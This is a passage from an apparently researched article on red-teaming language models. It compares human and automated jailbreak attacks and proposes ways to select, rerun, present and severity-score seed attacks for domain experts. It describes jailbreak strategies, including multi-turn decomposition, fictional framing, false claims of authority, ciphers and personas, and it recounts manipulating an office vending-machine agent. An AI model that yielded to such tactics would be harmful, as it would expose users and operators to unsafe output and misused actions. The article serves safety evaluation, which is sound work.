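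A seed from such an agent is fitted to the target's particular weaknesses. That makes it strong, but it may stop working when the developer updates the model. Some successful attacks also exploit the scoring. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the target had instructions to avoid emojis and symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the reply as a violation.

Agents can also run existing techniques without any special training. Help Net Security describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that took plain-language goals from a single operator and ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. About 570 of them (85%) succeeded. The attacks used three attack methods and five transforms, so they cover only about fifteen combinations, although the attacking model can vary what it writes within each method. Llama Scout is a mid-sized open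 model from April 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged them.

### Human generalists

The fullest public record of how skilled generalists work is Scale AI's *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Most of the people recruited for the study had tested at least three leading language models before release, and only a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. Each had up to 30 minutes to get a model to carry out a harmful request, with no information from colleagues who had tried before. If the first person failed to get a complete answer, or a reviewer rejected the answer, another person could start from scratch.

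Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% needed more than one message. One common approach was to ask a series of questions that each looked harmless but together added up to a harmful request. The team published 537 successful conversations and recorded for each the main tactic, the time taken and a note in which the tester explained the attack's design and mentioned other ideas they had tried.

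That note may be as useful to an expert as the conversation itself. A physician who knows why the fourth message worked can rebuild the attack around a different drug, but automated attacks usually come without an explanation. Crowdworkers are less dependable than these testers. In 2022, Anthropic found that some of its crowdworkers had reused one template many times.

In the same project, the team also asked generalists to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. The generalists had no background in the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so the team lifted the time limit. The testers still succeeded less often than on the general requests, but more often than all the automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues suspect that extracting such technical knowledge takes an attacker with experience in the field. The two tasks used different questions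 and grading, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the case for passing a generalist's attack on to an expert.

### Who finds more

In 2024, human testers clearly outperformed automated attacks. Li and colleagues tested four defences on 240 harmful requests, comparing human testers with six automated attacks that were each limited to a single message. In the middle column, a request counts as a success if any of the six automated attacks worked.

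| Defence | Six automated attacks together | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (three attacks, run by the defence's developers) | 70.4% |

The paper's main claim is that people achieved success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. This holds for LAT, where no single automated attack exceeded 6%, and for CYGNET, though its developers ran the automated tests in a different setup. People succeeded only about half the time against RR, and DERTA was already vulnerable to automated attacks. The human testers could also send several messages, and up to three people tried each request. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a direct comparison. The results show that automated single-message attacks were a poor guide to what a person could do in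 conversation.

A year later, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence in the other direction from Crucible, a free website run by Dreadnode where visitors try to make language models reveal secrets or break rules. The dataset covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

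These rates measure whether a user ever solved a challenge, however many attempts it took. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, that difference alone would produce success rates of about 99% for automated sessions and 8% for manual ones. Users also chose their own method, so those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or more persistent. Mulla and colleagues point out that people tend to automate when a challenge is hard. More than half of the "automated" cases combined scripts with manual work, and these had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for pure automation.

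Two Crucible sessions produced attacks that would differ in their usefulness as seeds. In one, a script sent 614 variations of a database request before one with a slightly misspelt name got through. In another challenge, a user succeeded on the 12th attempt by presenting the secret as the answer to a riddle. An expert could immediately reuse the riddle format for another subject. The misspelling reveals a real weakness but gives an expert much less to build on.

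GPT-Red's success on the scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection contest is harder to explain by persistence or self-selection. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. With a single attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants. It did better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, cancel another customer's order and offer a newly ordered item worth over $100 for $0.50. In the attack OpenAI describes, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator, much as the generalist in the pharmacy example claimed that somebody had approved the dose.

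OpenAI's paper says in a footnote that the contest result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider. GPT-Red also had less training on multi-message attacks and on getting models to give forbidden advice, the attacks that matter most to a physician or a chemist. Dreadnode's agent has not been formally compared with expert testers. One of its creators told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long-range reasoning, manipulation that depends on context, and new kinds of attack.

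These studies used different targets, tasks and budgets, so they do not form a single trend. They show that people outperformed software in 2024 partly because the software was limited to one message, and that by 2026 a trained agent could beat people at prompt injection. Nobody has shown the same for specialised harms, where it takes an expert to judge whether an attack succeeded.

### Strong seeds and few strategies

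Automated seeds can now be much better than those in the GPT-4 trial, where Garak's template prompts had the lowest success rate of any source. By 2026, automated attackers could start from a description of a goal instead of a human-written attack. An organiser who repeated the trial could give experts attacks that software had tailored to the target. It is reasonable to expect that seeding might then have a larger effect than Slack and colleagues found, but nobody has tested this with experts.

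The size of a stock of attacks is a poor guide to its variety. If an organiser drew 20 seeds at random from the 5,616 successes at the end of Tava's runs, about 13 would present the request as fiction or a hypothetical. Role play made up 2.2% of the successes, so there is a 64% chance (0.978²⁰) that the experts would see no examples of it. They would almost certainly see no false claim of authority. Drawing 200 seeds would bring in a few cases of role play, but somebody would also have to read about 126 fictional or hypothetical requests. The generalists' collection is smaller and has a tactic and a note attached to each conversation, so it would be easier to sort into different strategies before the experts saw it.

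## Choosing seeds and presenting them to experts

An organiser may have thousands of logged successes and only a few dozen expert hours. Before an attack becomes a seed, the organiser should rerun it on the current version of the model, have a second judge check it, score its severity and group it with attacks that use the same strategy. The organiser can then select the seeds and remove anything the expert doesn't need to see. Nobody appears to have tested this whole process with experts. The case for it rests mostly on arithmetic and reasoning, with some support from automated systems that take similar steps.

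### Rerunning logged attacks

Language models pick their words partly at random, so an attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If a scanner sends an attack ten times, as in the GPT-4 trial, one that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. It will probably be logged as a success, but an expert who tries it will see it fail nine times out of ten.

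Weak attacks like this can make up most of the successes in a log. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 prompts ten times each, and 50 of them work 80% of the time while the other 950 work 2% of the time. The 50 strong prompts will almost certainly all succeed at least once, but so will about 174 of the weak ones (950 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰)), so about 78% of the 224 successful prompts will be weak. If the organiser reruns each of the 224 five times and keeps those that succeed at least three times, about 47 strong prompts remain and almost certainly no weak ones. The reruns take 1,120 replies, compared with 10,000 for the original scan. Only the new tries should count, because the prompts were selected for having succeeded in the original scan.

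An attack that works 10% of the time is still a real weakness, since an attacker can try it ten times, and it belongs in the report to the developer. But it makes a poor seed because the expert would need ten tries on average to see it work once. Ten failures in a row don't prove that an attack has stopped working, because its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. An attack with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

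Reruns also reveal attacks that the developer has blocked since the scan. Conversations are harder to rerun than single prompts. In a logged conversation, the tester's third message responds to the model's second reply. If a new version of the model replies differently, that third message may no longer make sense. Before discarding the attack, the organiser should have a generalist try the same approach with messages adapted to the new replies.

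Builders of automated systems take similar precautions. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) describes software that reads research papers about attacks, writes code for the promising techniques and keeps them in a library. It first tries each new technique on a small set of test requests, and revises the code if fewer than 30% succeed. After a run, the team also retested the ten best combinations of techniques, because the success rates the software had recorded might be inaccurate.

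### Checking with a second judge

A rerun can show that the model still gives the same kind of reply, but the first judge may have been wrong about that reply. Judges can differ widely. In the tournament described in *RedTWIZ* (2025), a static analysis tool (software that inspects code without running it) credited most of the successful attacks by the team's system, while human annotators credited only a small fraction. The annotators awarded no points against one of the five defending models. The tool and the annotators may have been checking for different kinds of failure, so the gap is not an error rate. But an organiser would have got a very different set of seeds from the tool's list than from the annotators'.

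A second judge helps most when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose that 60 out of 100 logged successes are real, and that a second judge accepts 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 62 attacks, of which 87% are real. If the second judge is the same model with slightly different instructions, it may accept 80% of the false successes, because the replies that fooled the first judge also fool the second. Then 86 attacks remain, and only 63% are real, hardly better than before. (The figures are invented.)

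For specialised harms, a second judge without the relevant knowledge can confirm only that the model didn't refuse. The organiser can still use the attack as a seed, but should mark its success as unconfirmed, because the expert may otherwise spend an hour extending a recipe that never worked.

### Scoring severity and grouping by strategy

An attack's severity score is provisional until an expert has read the attack. The generalist in the pharmacy example called her attack minor, but the pharmacist found that it could damage a customer's liver. He would never have seen it if the organiser had discarded every low-scoring attack. It is safer to record whether the scorer knew the subject, and to keep some low-scoring attacks when the scorer did not.

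Grouping matters because even a carefully assembled collection can be lopsided. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 attacks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, red teamers at the British and American AI safety institutes, and academic papers. The researchers wanted broad coverage of realistic techniques, yet 19 of the 28 attacks use ciphers to disguise the request and the reply. The collection may still have suited their purpose, since the ciphers may differ from one another and some attacks combine several strategies. But an organiser who drew five seeds from it at random would get three or four cipher attacks on average, and these would be of little use to a physician who wants to know what the model tells worried patients.

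The most common attacks are not always the most successful. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the conversations from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of attack. It reports that the family of impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 conversations, 51% of the total, while a family it calls data poisoning had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. Choosing seeds at random would favour impersonation and fictional scenarios, while ranking families by success rate would favour data poisoning. An organiser who groups the attacks first can take some from each family.

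Software can do a first sort using embeddings, but an embedding reflects a text's subject as well as its strategy. Two painkiller attacks with different strategies may have more similar embeddings than two attacks that both use a false approval but concern different medicines. A person or a model should therefore label each attack's strategy, and somebody should check a sample of the labels.

### A rule for selecting seeds

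Once the attacks have severity scores and the organiser has a measure of how different they are, a simple rule can balance the two. The organiser takes the most severe attack first. After that, each remaining candidate gets the score

λ × severity + (1 − λ) × distance to the nearest chosen seed

and the organiser adds the candidate with the highest score, recalculates the distances and repeats. Both severity and distance run from 0 to 1. The weight λ (lambda) also lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much severity counts relative to difference. The rule resembles maximal marginal relevance, a method for keeping near-duplicates out of search results.

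Suppose the pharmacy chain has chosen attack A, which uses a false approval for an overdose of heart medicine and has a severity of 0.9. Attack B uses the same false approval for a blood thinner. Its severity is 0.8 and its distance from A is 0.1. In attack C, a parent gives a child's weight in pounds and the chatbot miscalculates the dose. Its severity is 0.5 and its distance from A is 0.8.

At λ = 0.5, B scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and C scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The organiser picks C, although B is more severe. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.7, so the organiser would pick B only if severity had a weight above 0.7.

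The next table adds attack D, in which a parent gives a child's age in months, to show why the distances need recalculating.

| Candidate | Severity | Distance to A | Score after choosing A | Distance to the nearer of A and C | Score after choosing A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: false approval, blood thinner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| C: child's weight in pounds | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | Already chosen | Already chosen |
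| D: child's age in months | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

D is a close second in the first round. But it is very similar to C, so it adds little once C is among the seeds, and B then ranks above it.

The rule's choices depend on the scales of severity and distance. If severities range from 0.1 to 0.9 but all distances lie between 0.35 and 0.50, as can happen with embeddings of texts on one subject, then λ = 0.5 amounts to choosing by severity, because severity can change a score by up to 0.4 and distance by only 0.075. Replacing both measures with ranks solves this. Organisers can also do without embeddings by setting the distance to 0 if two attacks share both strategy and failure, 0.5 if they share one, and 1 if they share neither.

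The distance term also favours odd prompts, such as a garbled one that succeeded by accident, because they are far from everything else. This is another reason to rerun and check attacks before selecting them. No experiment shows which λ is best. A low value makes sense when first exploring a new model. A high value makes sense when the organiser already knows which failure matters most and wants experts to find out how bad it can get.

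The organiser also has to decide whether to give all the experts the same seeds. In an automated test of the persona method by Deng and colleagues, an average of 15.3% of attacks on six target models succeeded when no persona was used. When the attacker kept the persona of a historical revisionist for every request, the rate rose to 25.7%, but a score for variety of wording fell from 0.592 to 0.580. When the software instead generated personas to suit each request, the success rate was 22.3% and the variety score was 0.632. The test varied personas rather than seeds and used a model rather than experts, but it suggests that giving different experts different seeds could preserve variety while keeping most of the gain in success.

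### Choosing by past success

AutoRedTeamer selects attacks mainly by what has worked before. It keeps a memory of earlier requests, the techniques it tried on them, and each technique's success rate, cost and number of uses. When a new request comes in, it looks up similar requests by their embeddings, and a language model uses this record to pick the next technique.

Zhou and colleagues report that the memory raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 43% to 69% on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It also reduced the number of queries needed from 24 to 16. When the software picked techniques at random, the success rate was only 12%, but that is an easy baseline to beat, because one technique in the starting library reached 53% on its own.

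Zhou and colleagues say the selection balances proven combinations against techniques the software has seldom used. But the language model determines this balance, and there is no weight like λ that an organiser could set or inspect. Late in a run, the software chose effective, low-cost techniques more often, while it rarely used some others as follow-ups. The team describes the later choices as more diverse, but their comparison of the software with and without memory measures only success and cost.

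Selecting techniques by past success can also exclude good ones by chance. A technique that works 30% of the time fails twice in a row 49% of the time. If a second technique, no better than the first, happens to succeed on one of its first two tries, a selector that always takes the higher recorded rate will never go back to the first. Similarly, if an organiser ranked seeds by how often earlier experts had succeeded with them, experts would keep receiving the early favourites and the other seeds would not be tried again.

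Past success is more useful to an organiser as a threshold than as a ranking. An attack that passes its reruns works well enough to be a seed. Among those that pass, severity and distance are better reasons to choose one over another than a higher success rate, such as 90% instead of 70%.

### What to leave out

Experts need only part of each log entry. They should know which version of the model the attack worked on and how often it succeeded in the reruns, so that they don't conclude from a single refusal that the attack no longer works. If the generalist explained why the attack worked, that explanation is worth including. Experts don't need the failed drafts, the near-duplicates or the names of testers and customers.

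Earlier ratings are better left out as well. An expert who reads that someone rated an attack as minor may start from that view and lose some of the independence that made their opinion valuable. This inference is based on how people generally respond to a first estimate, and nobody seems to have tested it in red teaming.

Some replies are dangerous or distressing. Feffer and colleagues warn that the outputs of their experiment exposed them to stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. When they published an example about a poison, they cut it off before the steps that would have made it usable. An organiser can shorten a seed in the same way if the expert only needs to see how the attack got past the refusal, but a chemist judging whether the instructions would work needs to read them in full.

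### Three forms of seed

An organiser can show the expert the whole conversation, describe only its strategy, or name only the failure. The table uses the pharmacy example to show the expected effects of each. The entries on speed and originality are based on reasoning, and no published trial has compared the three forms by testing them on experts.

| Form | What the pharmacist would receive | Expected speed | Expected originality |
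|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | All four messages and the chatbot's replies | Highest, because he can resend the attack and change one detail | Lowest, because the wording, the strategy and the medicine are all there to copy |
| Description of the strategy | "The customer claims that somebody in authority has approved the dose" | Medium, because he has to write the conversation himself and may fail at first | Freer in wording and subject, but the strategy stays the same |
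| Name of the failure | "The chatbot recommends a dose above the limit" | Lowest, because it doesn't help him get past refusals | Freer in strategy, but every expert looks for the same failure |

Slack and colleagues gave experts successful attacks, which is closest to the first row, so their result doesn't show whether a one-line description would have worked as well. A transcript may save little time for experts who already know how to get past refusals, but those who don't may need more than a description.

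The third form could have a drawback that the table doesn't show. In their simulation, Feffer and colleagues varied how precisely the instructions named the harm. Across all target models, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad area such as physical harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one, and 17.3% when they also gave a specific example. These differences were small, but for physical harm on GLM-5.2, which Feffer and colleagues describe as heavily guarded, the rate fell from 13.9% with the broad area to about 5% with either of the more precise versions. They attribute the drop to the model refusing explicit requests. The attackers were AI models, and an expert might be less likely to ask for a named harm directly.

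Organisers can present a seed in different forms as the task goes on. The expert could begin with the name of the failure, get the description after twenty minutes without success, and open the transcript only if the description didn't help. The order matters because an expert can't forget a transcript after reading it. A Korean study of stereotypes, one of the real exercises whose instructions Feffer and colleagues reused, took a somewhat similar approach. It gave participants a card of strategies and told them to consult it if they found it hard to attack the model.

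There is no settled standard for choosing seeds and presenting them to experts. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) announced a workshop in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* to look for ways to support people and AI in joint red teaming. They said it might identify, for example, libraries of scenarios and methods for calibrating automated work against human expertise.

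### Extend, take inspiration or avoid

The instruction that comes with a seed may matter as much as the seed's form. An expert can be asked to extend the attack, take inspiration from it, or avoid it.

Extending should be the fastest approach, because the expert starts from a success and pushes it further, as the pharmacist did when he noticed the cold remedy. It should also suit the search for more serious harm, since the expert spends all their time on the content of the reply. Originality will be low, but the organiser asked for extensions.

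Taking inspiration from a seed leaves the expert more to decide than extending it does. The pharmacist did this when he tried the false approval on a heart medicine. It should also take longer, because a technique that worked for one subject can fail for another. The originality of the result will depend on the expert, who may borrow an idea or merely replace one drug name with another.

An expert who is told to avoid the seed has to find a failure another way. This should be the slowest of the three, since the seed no longer helps the expert get past refusals. The expert still learns from the seed what is already known, and so can avoid repeating it by accident. But people who have just read an example may find it hard to think beyond it, a problem psychologists have studied as fixation. A short description is probably safer than a transcript because it has fewer details to fixate on.

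Slack and colleagues offered the first two instructions but did not report the results separately. No published study appears to have tried the third with expert red teamers.

Three forms and three instructions make nine combinations, which helps to explain why nobody has tested them all. Detecting a six-point difference between two success rates of about 50% takes roughly 1,090 independent tasks per group, so nine separate groups would need 9,810. A factorial design would need only 3,270 in total, which would give each form and each instruction 1,090. The organiser would assign form and instruction independently at random, then compare all the transcript tasks with all the description tasks, whatever their instruction. This works only if the effect of the form is about the same under every instruction, which may not be true, because a transcript could help an expert who has to extend the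 attack but hinder one who has to avoid it.

### What simulated attackers show about examples

Feffer and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on red-teaming instructions, a review of 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some gave no examples, others suggested topics, and a few included complete attacks. In instructions for people, examples mostly helped testers tell a valid finding from an invalid one, while in instructions for AI attackers they showed a successful attack to imitate. An expert could use a seed both to judge whether a finding is valid and as an attack to imitate.

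In a simulation of 22,500 attacks by AI models, the success rate was 0.217 with worked examples and 0.144 without. The researchers did not assign examples independently of the templates, which were the original instructions from five real exercises.

Only two of the five templates, one from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study and one from a competition by the UK's AI Security Institute, contained examples. They were also the longest, at 169 and 373 words, while the other three had between 73 and 159. The statistical model took length into account, but the effect of examples is still hard to separate from the two templates' other differences from the rest. The 20,812 usable results all come from the same five templates, so the effective sample size for this question is closer to five.

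A repeat of the simulation with a stronger attacker shows the problem. When the analysis allowed for other differences between the templates, the main test for an effect of examples was no longer significant (p = 0.083), although a second test was (p = 0.035). Both became clearly significant only after the researchers dropped that allowance. They explain, correctly, that the allowance and the effect of examples could account for the same differences, but this also means that we can't separate the two using these data.

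Some of the "worked examples" were also topics rather than attacks. In its instructions, Anthropic listed topics to try, such as asking for help with something illegal, and did not claim that any had succeeded. The strategy card in the Korean study may be closer to a seed, but it counted as no example. The advantage was large for attacks on people's autonomy (25.3% against 12.9%) and for physical harm (18.4% against 10.4%), but small for psychological harm (20.7% against 19.1%).

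A better test would use one set of instructions and add an example of a successful attack to a random half of the copies. This would cost little with AI attackers. The test should also measure how much the resulting attacks resemble the example, because Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example works by giving the attacker a pattern to imitate. If so, a higher success rate may come with less varied attacks.

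### What practitioners said while they worked

The eleven practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues were not domain experts in the way a pharmacist is. Each spent about ten minutes attacking a model by hand, ten minutes using software that offered fixed categories of harm and styles of attack, and half an hour using the persona tool. They thought aloud throughout and had a short interview afterward.

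Some participants found the AI's suggestions useful even when they did not follow them. One compared using them to brainstorming ideas for cocktails. Another saw a suggestion to use the persona's technical skill but instead wrote about a researcher on a deadline who lacked technical support, and that attempt succeeded. A third began to reuse a way of framing requests from earlier suggestions. Several said the suggestions helped when they were stuck.

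A think-aloud study like this is a good way to learn how a suggestion can lead to an attack. The researcher hears the participant read the suggestion, reject part of it and arrive at something else, steps that are missing from a log of the final prompts. One clear case is enough to show that a person can use a suggestion without copying it. Eleven participants are often enough to find out where people get stuck and what they wish they had.

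Without a control group, the study cannot show how much the suggestions helped. Participants who say they would never have thought of an idea alone are guessing. To check, researchers would need similar people who worked for the same time without suggestions. The first ten minutes, which participants spent working by hand, can't serve as this comparison because everyone did the sessions in the same order. By the time participants reached the persona tool, they had practised twice and were perhaps tired. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they recruited through their own network. People who know the builders of a tool may judge it more kindly, and talking while working may change how people attack.

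The one strong numerical result has the same limitation. Participants who made more edits to the AI's prompts had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer. Deng and colleagues conclude that refining a prompt seems more productive than writing another persona. If this carried over to seeds, it would favour giving an expert one seed and plenty of time over giving them ten. But each edit is another chance to succeed, and skilled attackers may edit more.

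The study is more useful for deciding what to test next. Three participants wanted the tool to include real cases from past incidents that their own teams had collected, which would bring it closer to offering seeds. Deng and colleagues propose labelling each suggestion with the mechanism behind it, such as "professional legitimacy", so that people can apply the idea to another subject. An organiser could easily combine the two by adding such a label to each transcript, but it is unclear whether experts would then borrow the idea or still copy the text.

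## Severity and what experts add

An expert who starts from a seed already knows that the attack worked. The expert's job is to find out how much harm the model's reply could do, and whether the same weakness can be used to get more harmful ones.

### Making a finding more serious

Experts first check whether the model's reply is correct and whether anybody could use it. Many successes turn out to be less severe than they looked, because a model can agree to a request and then write nothing useful, or confidently give a procedure that would fail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper about safeguards against jailbreaks, counts a reply as a success only if it scores at least half as much as a reply from a model without safeguards. Language models score the replies using rubrics, and a rubric might give half marks to a reply that lacks the one essential part.

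Experts also ask follow-up questions that a layperson would not think of. The generalist in the pharmacy example had no reason to mention kidney disease. The pharmacist knows that damaged kidneys remove some medicines slowly, so he might ask about a customer with kidney disease. A dose slightly too high for most people could be dangerous for that customer, although the attack has barely changed.

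Weaknesses that look minor on their own can be serious when combined. OpenAI's engineers at first considered some vulnerabilities in its AI agent "useless" because of existing safeguards, according to CyberScoop. Researchers then combined the vulnerabilities with a known technique for hijacking agents, and could take over another user's agent 50% of the time. In one Microsoft operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues learned which internal functions a system had, got the model to write a program that ran them, and used the program to extract private data.

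An expert can also test how far the model will go by changing one thing at a time. The pharmacist might raise the dose, then change the medicine, then the patient's age. A chatbot that exceeds the dose on the leaflet by at most 10% needs a different fix from one that agrees to any dose. If the harm involves a weapon, the expert should stop once the reply is clearly severe, because drawing out more would add danger without changing the score.

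### Published cases

The clearest published case of this kind is the takeover of OpenAI's agent by researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A known technique turned apparently harmless flaws into serious ones, much as a seed attack might. But nobody appears to have published the hours spent or results achieved by a comparable team without the technique.

OpenAI also describes continuing tests of its biological safeguards by the UK's AI Security Institute, which began in May 2025 and were not tied to a single launch. Testers who return to the same safeguards can build on their earlier findings. In another exercise, before the release of ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts, according to VentureBeat, and 16 of those attempts (about 15%) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. That exercise did not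 compare seeded with unseeded experts either.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. The team, at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. It used random search to combine them into 1,000 attacks, and experts guided the choice of another 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

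| Target model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 guided by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts' attacks were also more likely than random search's to work in three or more domains. But the experts achieved this by concentrating on a few effective techniques, and they didn't tailor their selection to any domain. That looks more like skill at attacking models than knowledge of chemistry. Random search is also a weak baseline, since it keeps using techniques that fail.

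Both approaches did best on the same combinations of model and domain (the rank correlation was 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts improved attacks on known weak points and did not find different kinds of vulnerability. The experts had little chance to find them, because they used the same building blocks as the random search. The experiment is good evidence that people can use known techniques much more effectively than random search does, but weaker evidence about severity, because an attack can work across a whole domain without producing the worst answers in it.

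### A scale with anchored levels

A rating of 3 out of 5 means little if each expert decides what a 3 is, a risk with the self-ratings that Slack and colleagues used. Anchored levels describe what a reply must contain to earn each score. An illustrative scale for misuse, where somebody wants help to cause harm, could look like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Too wrong to be of use | Right in outline, wrong on essential points | Small errors that a specialist could correct | No errors that an expert can find |
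| Completeness | Agrees to help but gives no content | General description | One essential part missing | Nothing essential missing |
| Gain over public sources | An ordinary search gives the same | Saves a novice some time | Gives a novice something they could not have put together | Helps a specialist |
| Scale of harm | None | One person, who would recover | Death or lasting injury of one or a few people | Many deaths |

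The organiser should decide before the exercise which scores count as severe, for example at least 2 in every row. An average of the rows would be a poor substitute, because high marks for completeness and scale would partly make up for an answer that doesn't work.

The misuse scale treats accuracy as making a reply more harmful, which is right for a poison recipe but wrong for the pharmacy chatbot, whose most dangerous replies would score 0 for accuracy because they are mistaken. For the chatbot, the first row should measure how far the advice departs from safe practice, and the third how hard it would be for a customer to notice the mistake. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. By that standard, the chatbot's error with a child's weight in pounds deserves more attention than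 it would get if judged by the dose alone.

How much an attack adds to what public sources offer changes over time. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for attacks that get past its cybersecurity safeguards. It scores how far the attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. If the first score is zero, scoring stops. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. An attack that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Red teams therefore need to rescore an old seed's severity as well as retest it.

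Under Anthropic's rules, a technique's score for gain also falls if it gives many outputs and only an expert could tell which ones work. Assessors can raise the final level if the attack combines with other open findings to create a greater risk, but they can't lower it.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3, with a description of each level. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

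Both proposals combine harm with the likelihood that somebody will use the attack, which helps a developer decide what to fix first. The combination is less suitable for comparing seeded with unseeded experts. Anthropic's scale gives a public technique the highest discoverability score, so experts whose seeds used one would score higher even if the model's replies were no more harmful. Organisers should score only the harm in the reply for that comparison.

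Severity scales for AI agents need different anchors because agents take actions as well as give answers. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) scores actions on seven levels, based on whether the agent could undo them, whether they affected another party and whether they expanded the agent's privileges. In the paper's tests, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but still allowed a leak to another party through a tool it did not filter.

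### Blind double scoring

In blind double scoring, two experts score each finding without knowing who produced it, whether the task had a seed, or what the other expert thought. The organiser mixes seeded and unseeded findings in random order and removes the tester's own rating. If a scorer might recognise the wording of a seed, the organiser can show only the model's reply and enough context to understand it. The organiser should also include a random sample of attempts that testers marked as failures. Otherwise, a group of strict testers would lose real findings before scoring.

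The experts will sometimes disagree, and averaging their scores can hide why. If one expert gives a 0 for gain and the other a 3, the first may know of a textbook that contains the answer. An average of 1.5 matches neither view, but a short discussion could settle the question. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) describes a stricter procedure in which four experts score each text. A text counts as a successful attack if all four call it harmful, and if only three do, a senior reviewer decides.

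In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried both matched raters and arbitration at Google. Their testers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Medical professionals rated the conversations on medical topics, and fact-checkers rated those on public debate. For hate speech and stereotypes, most of the raters belonged to the group under attack. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and added another rating, and the team kept all three ratings.

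Raters from the targeted group found a violation in 45% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For other raters, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither figure matches the table's separate rates of 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Taken separately, only hate speech showed a significant difference (50% against 41%). Raters from the targeted group objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes more often than other raters did.

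In STAR, matching the attackers to the group did not significantly change their success. Matching affected how people judged the attacks more than how well they attacked. The study does not show whether physicians judge medical replies better than laypeople do, because only medical professionals rated those replies.

Agreement among the raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa). Some raters interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story could break the rules. Others blamed the attacker when the model behaved well at first but was then tricked. Clearer anchors would remove some of these disagreements.

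STAR's two-point threshold for disagreement would also need to change for severity. If a score of 2 is severe and 1 is not, experts who differ by a single point can disagree about whether an attack is severe, which is the result that matters most. Any such disagreement should go to a third expert.

Microsoft's experience supports using specialists as scorers, though Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as a lesson from practice and give no figures for agreement. In several operations, they needed specialists to assess content that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate. They also think people have to judge how a reply would come across in another culture or to someone in distress. Microsoft is writing guidelines for the distress cases with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. By contrast, testers can usually reproduce security flaws and readily assess their severity.

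### Why average severity misleads

Suppose experts make 100 attempts without seeds and 100 with seeds. (The figures are invented.)

| | Unseeded | Seeded |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 40 | 60 |
| Severe findings | 12 | 15 |
| Severe share of successes | 30% | 25% |

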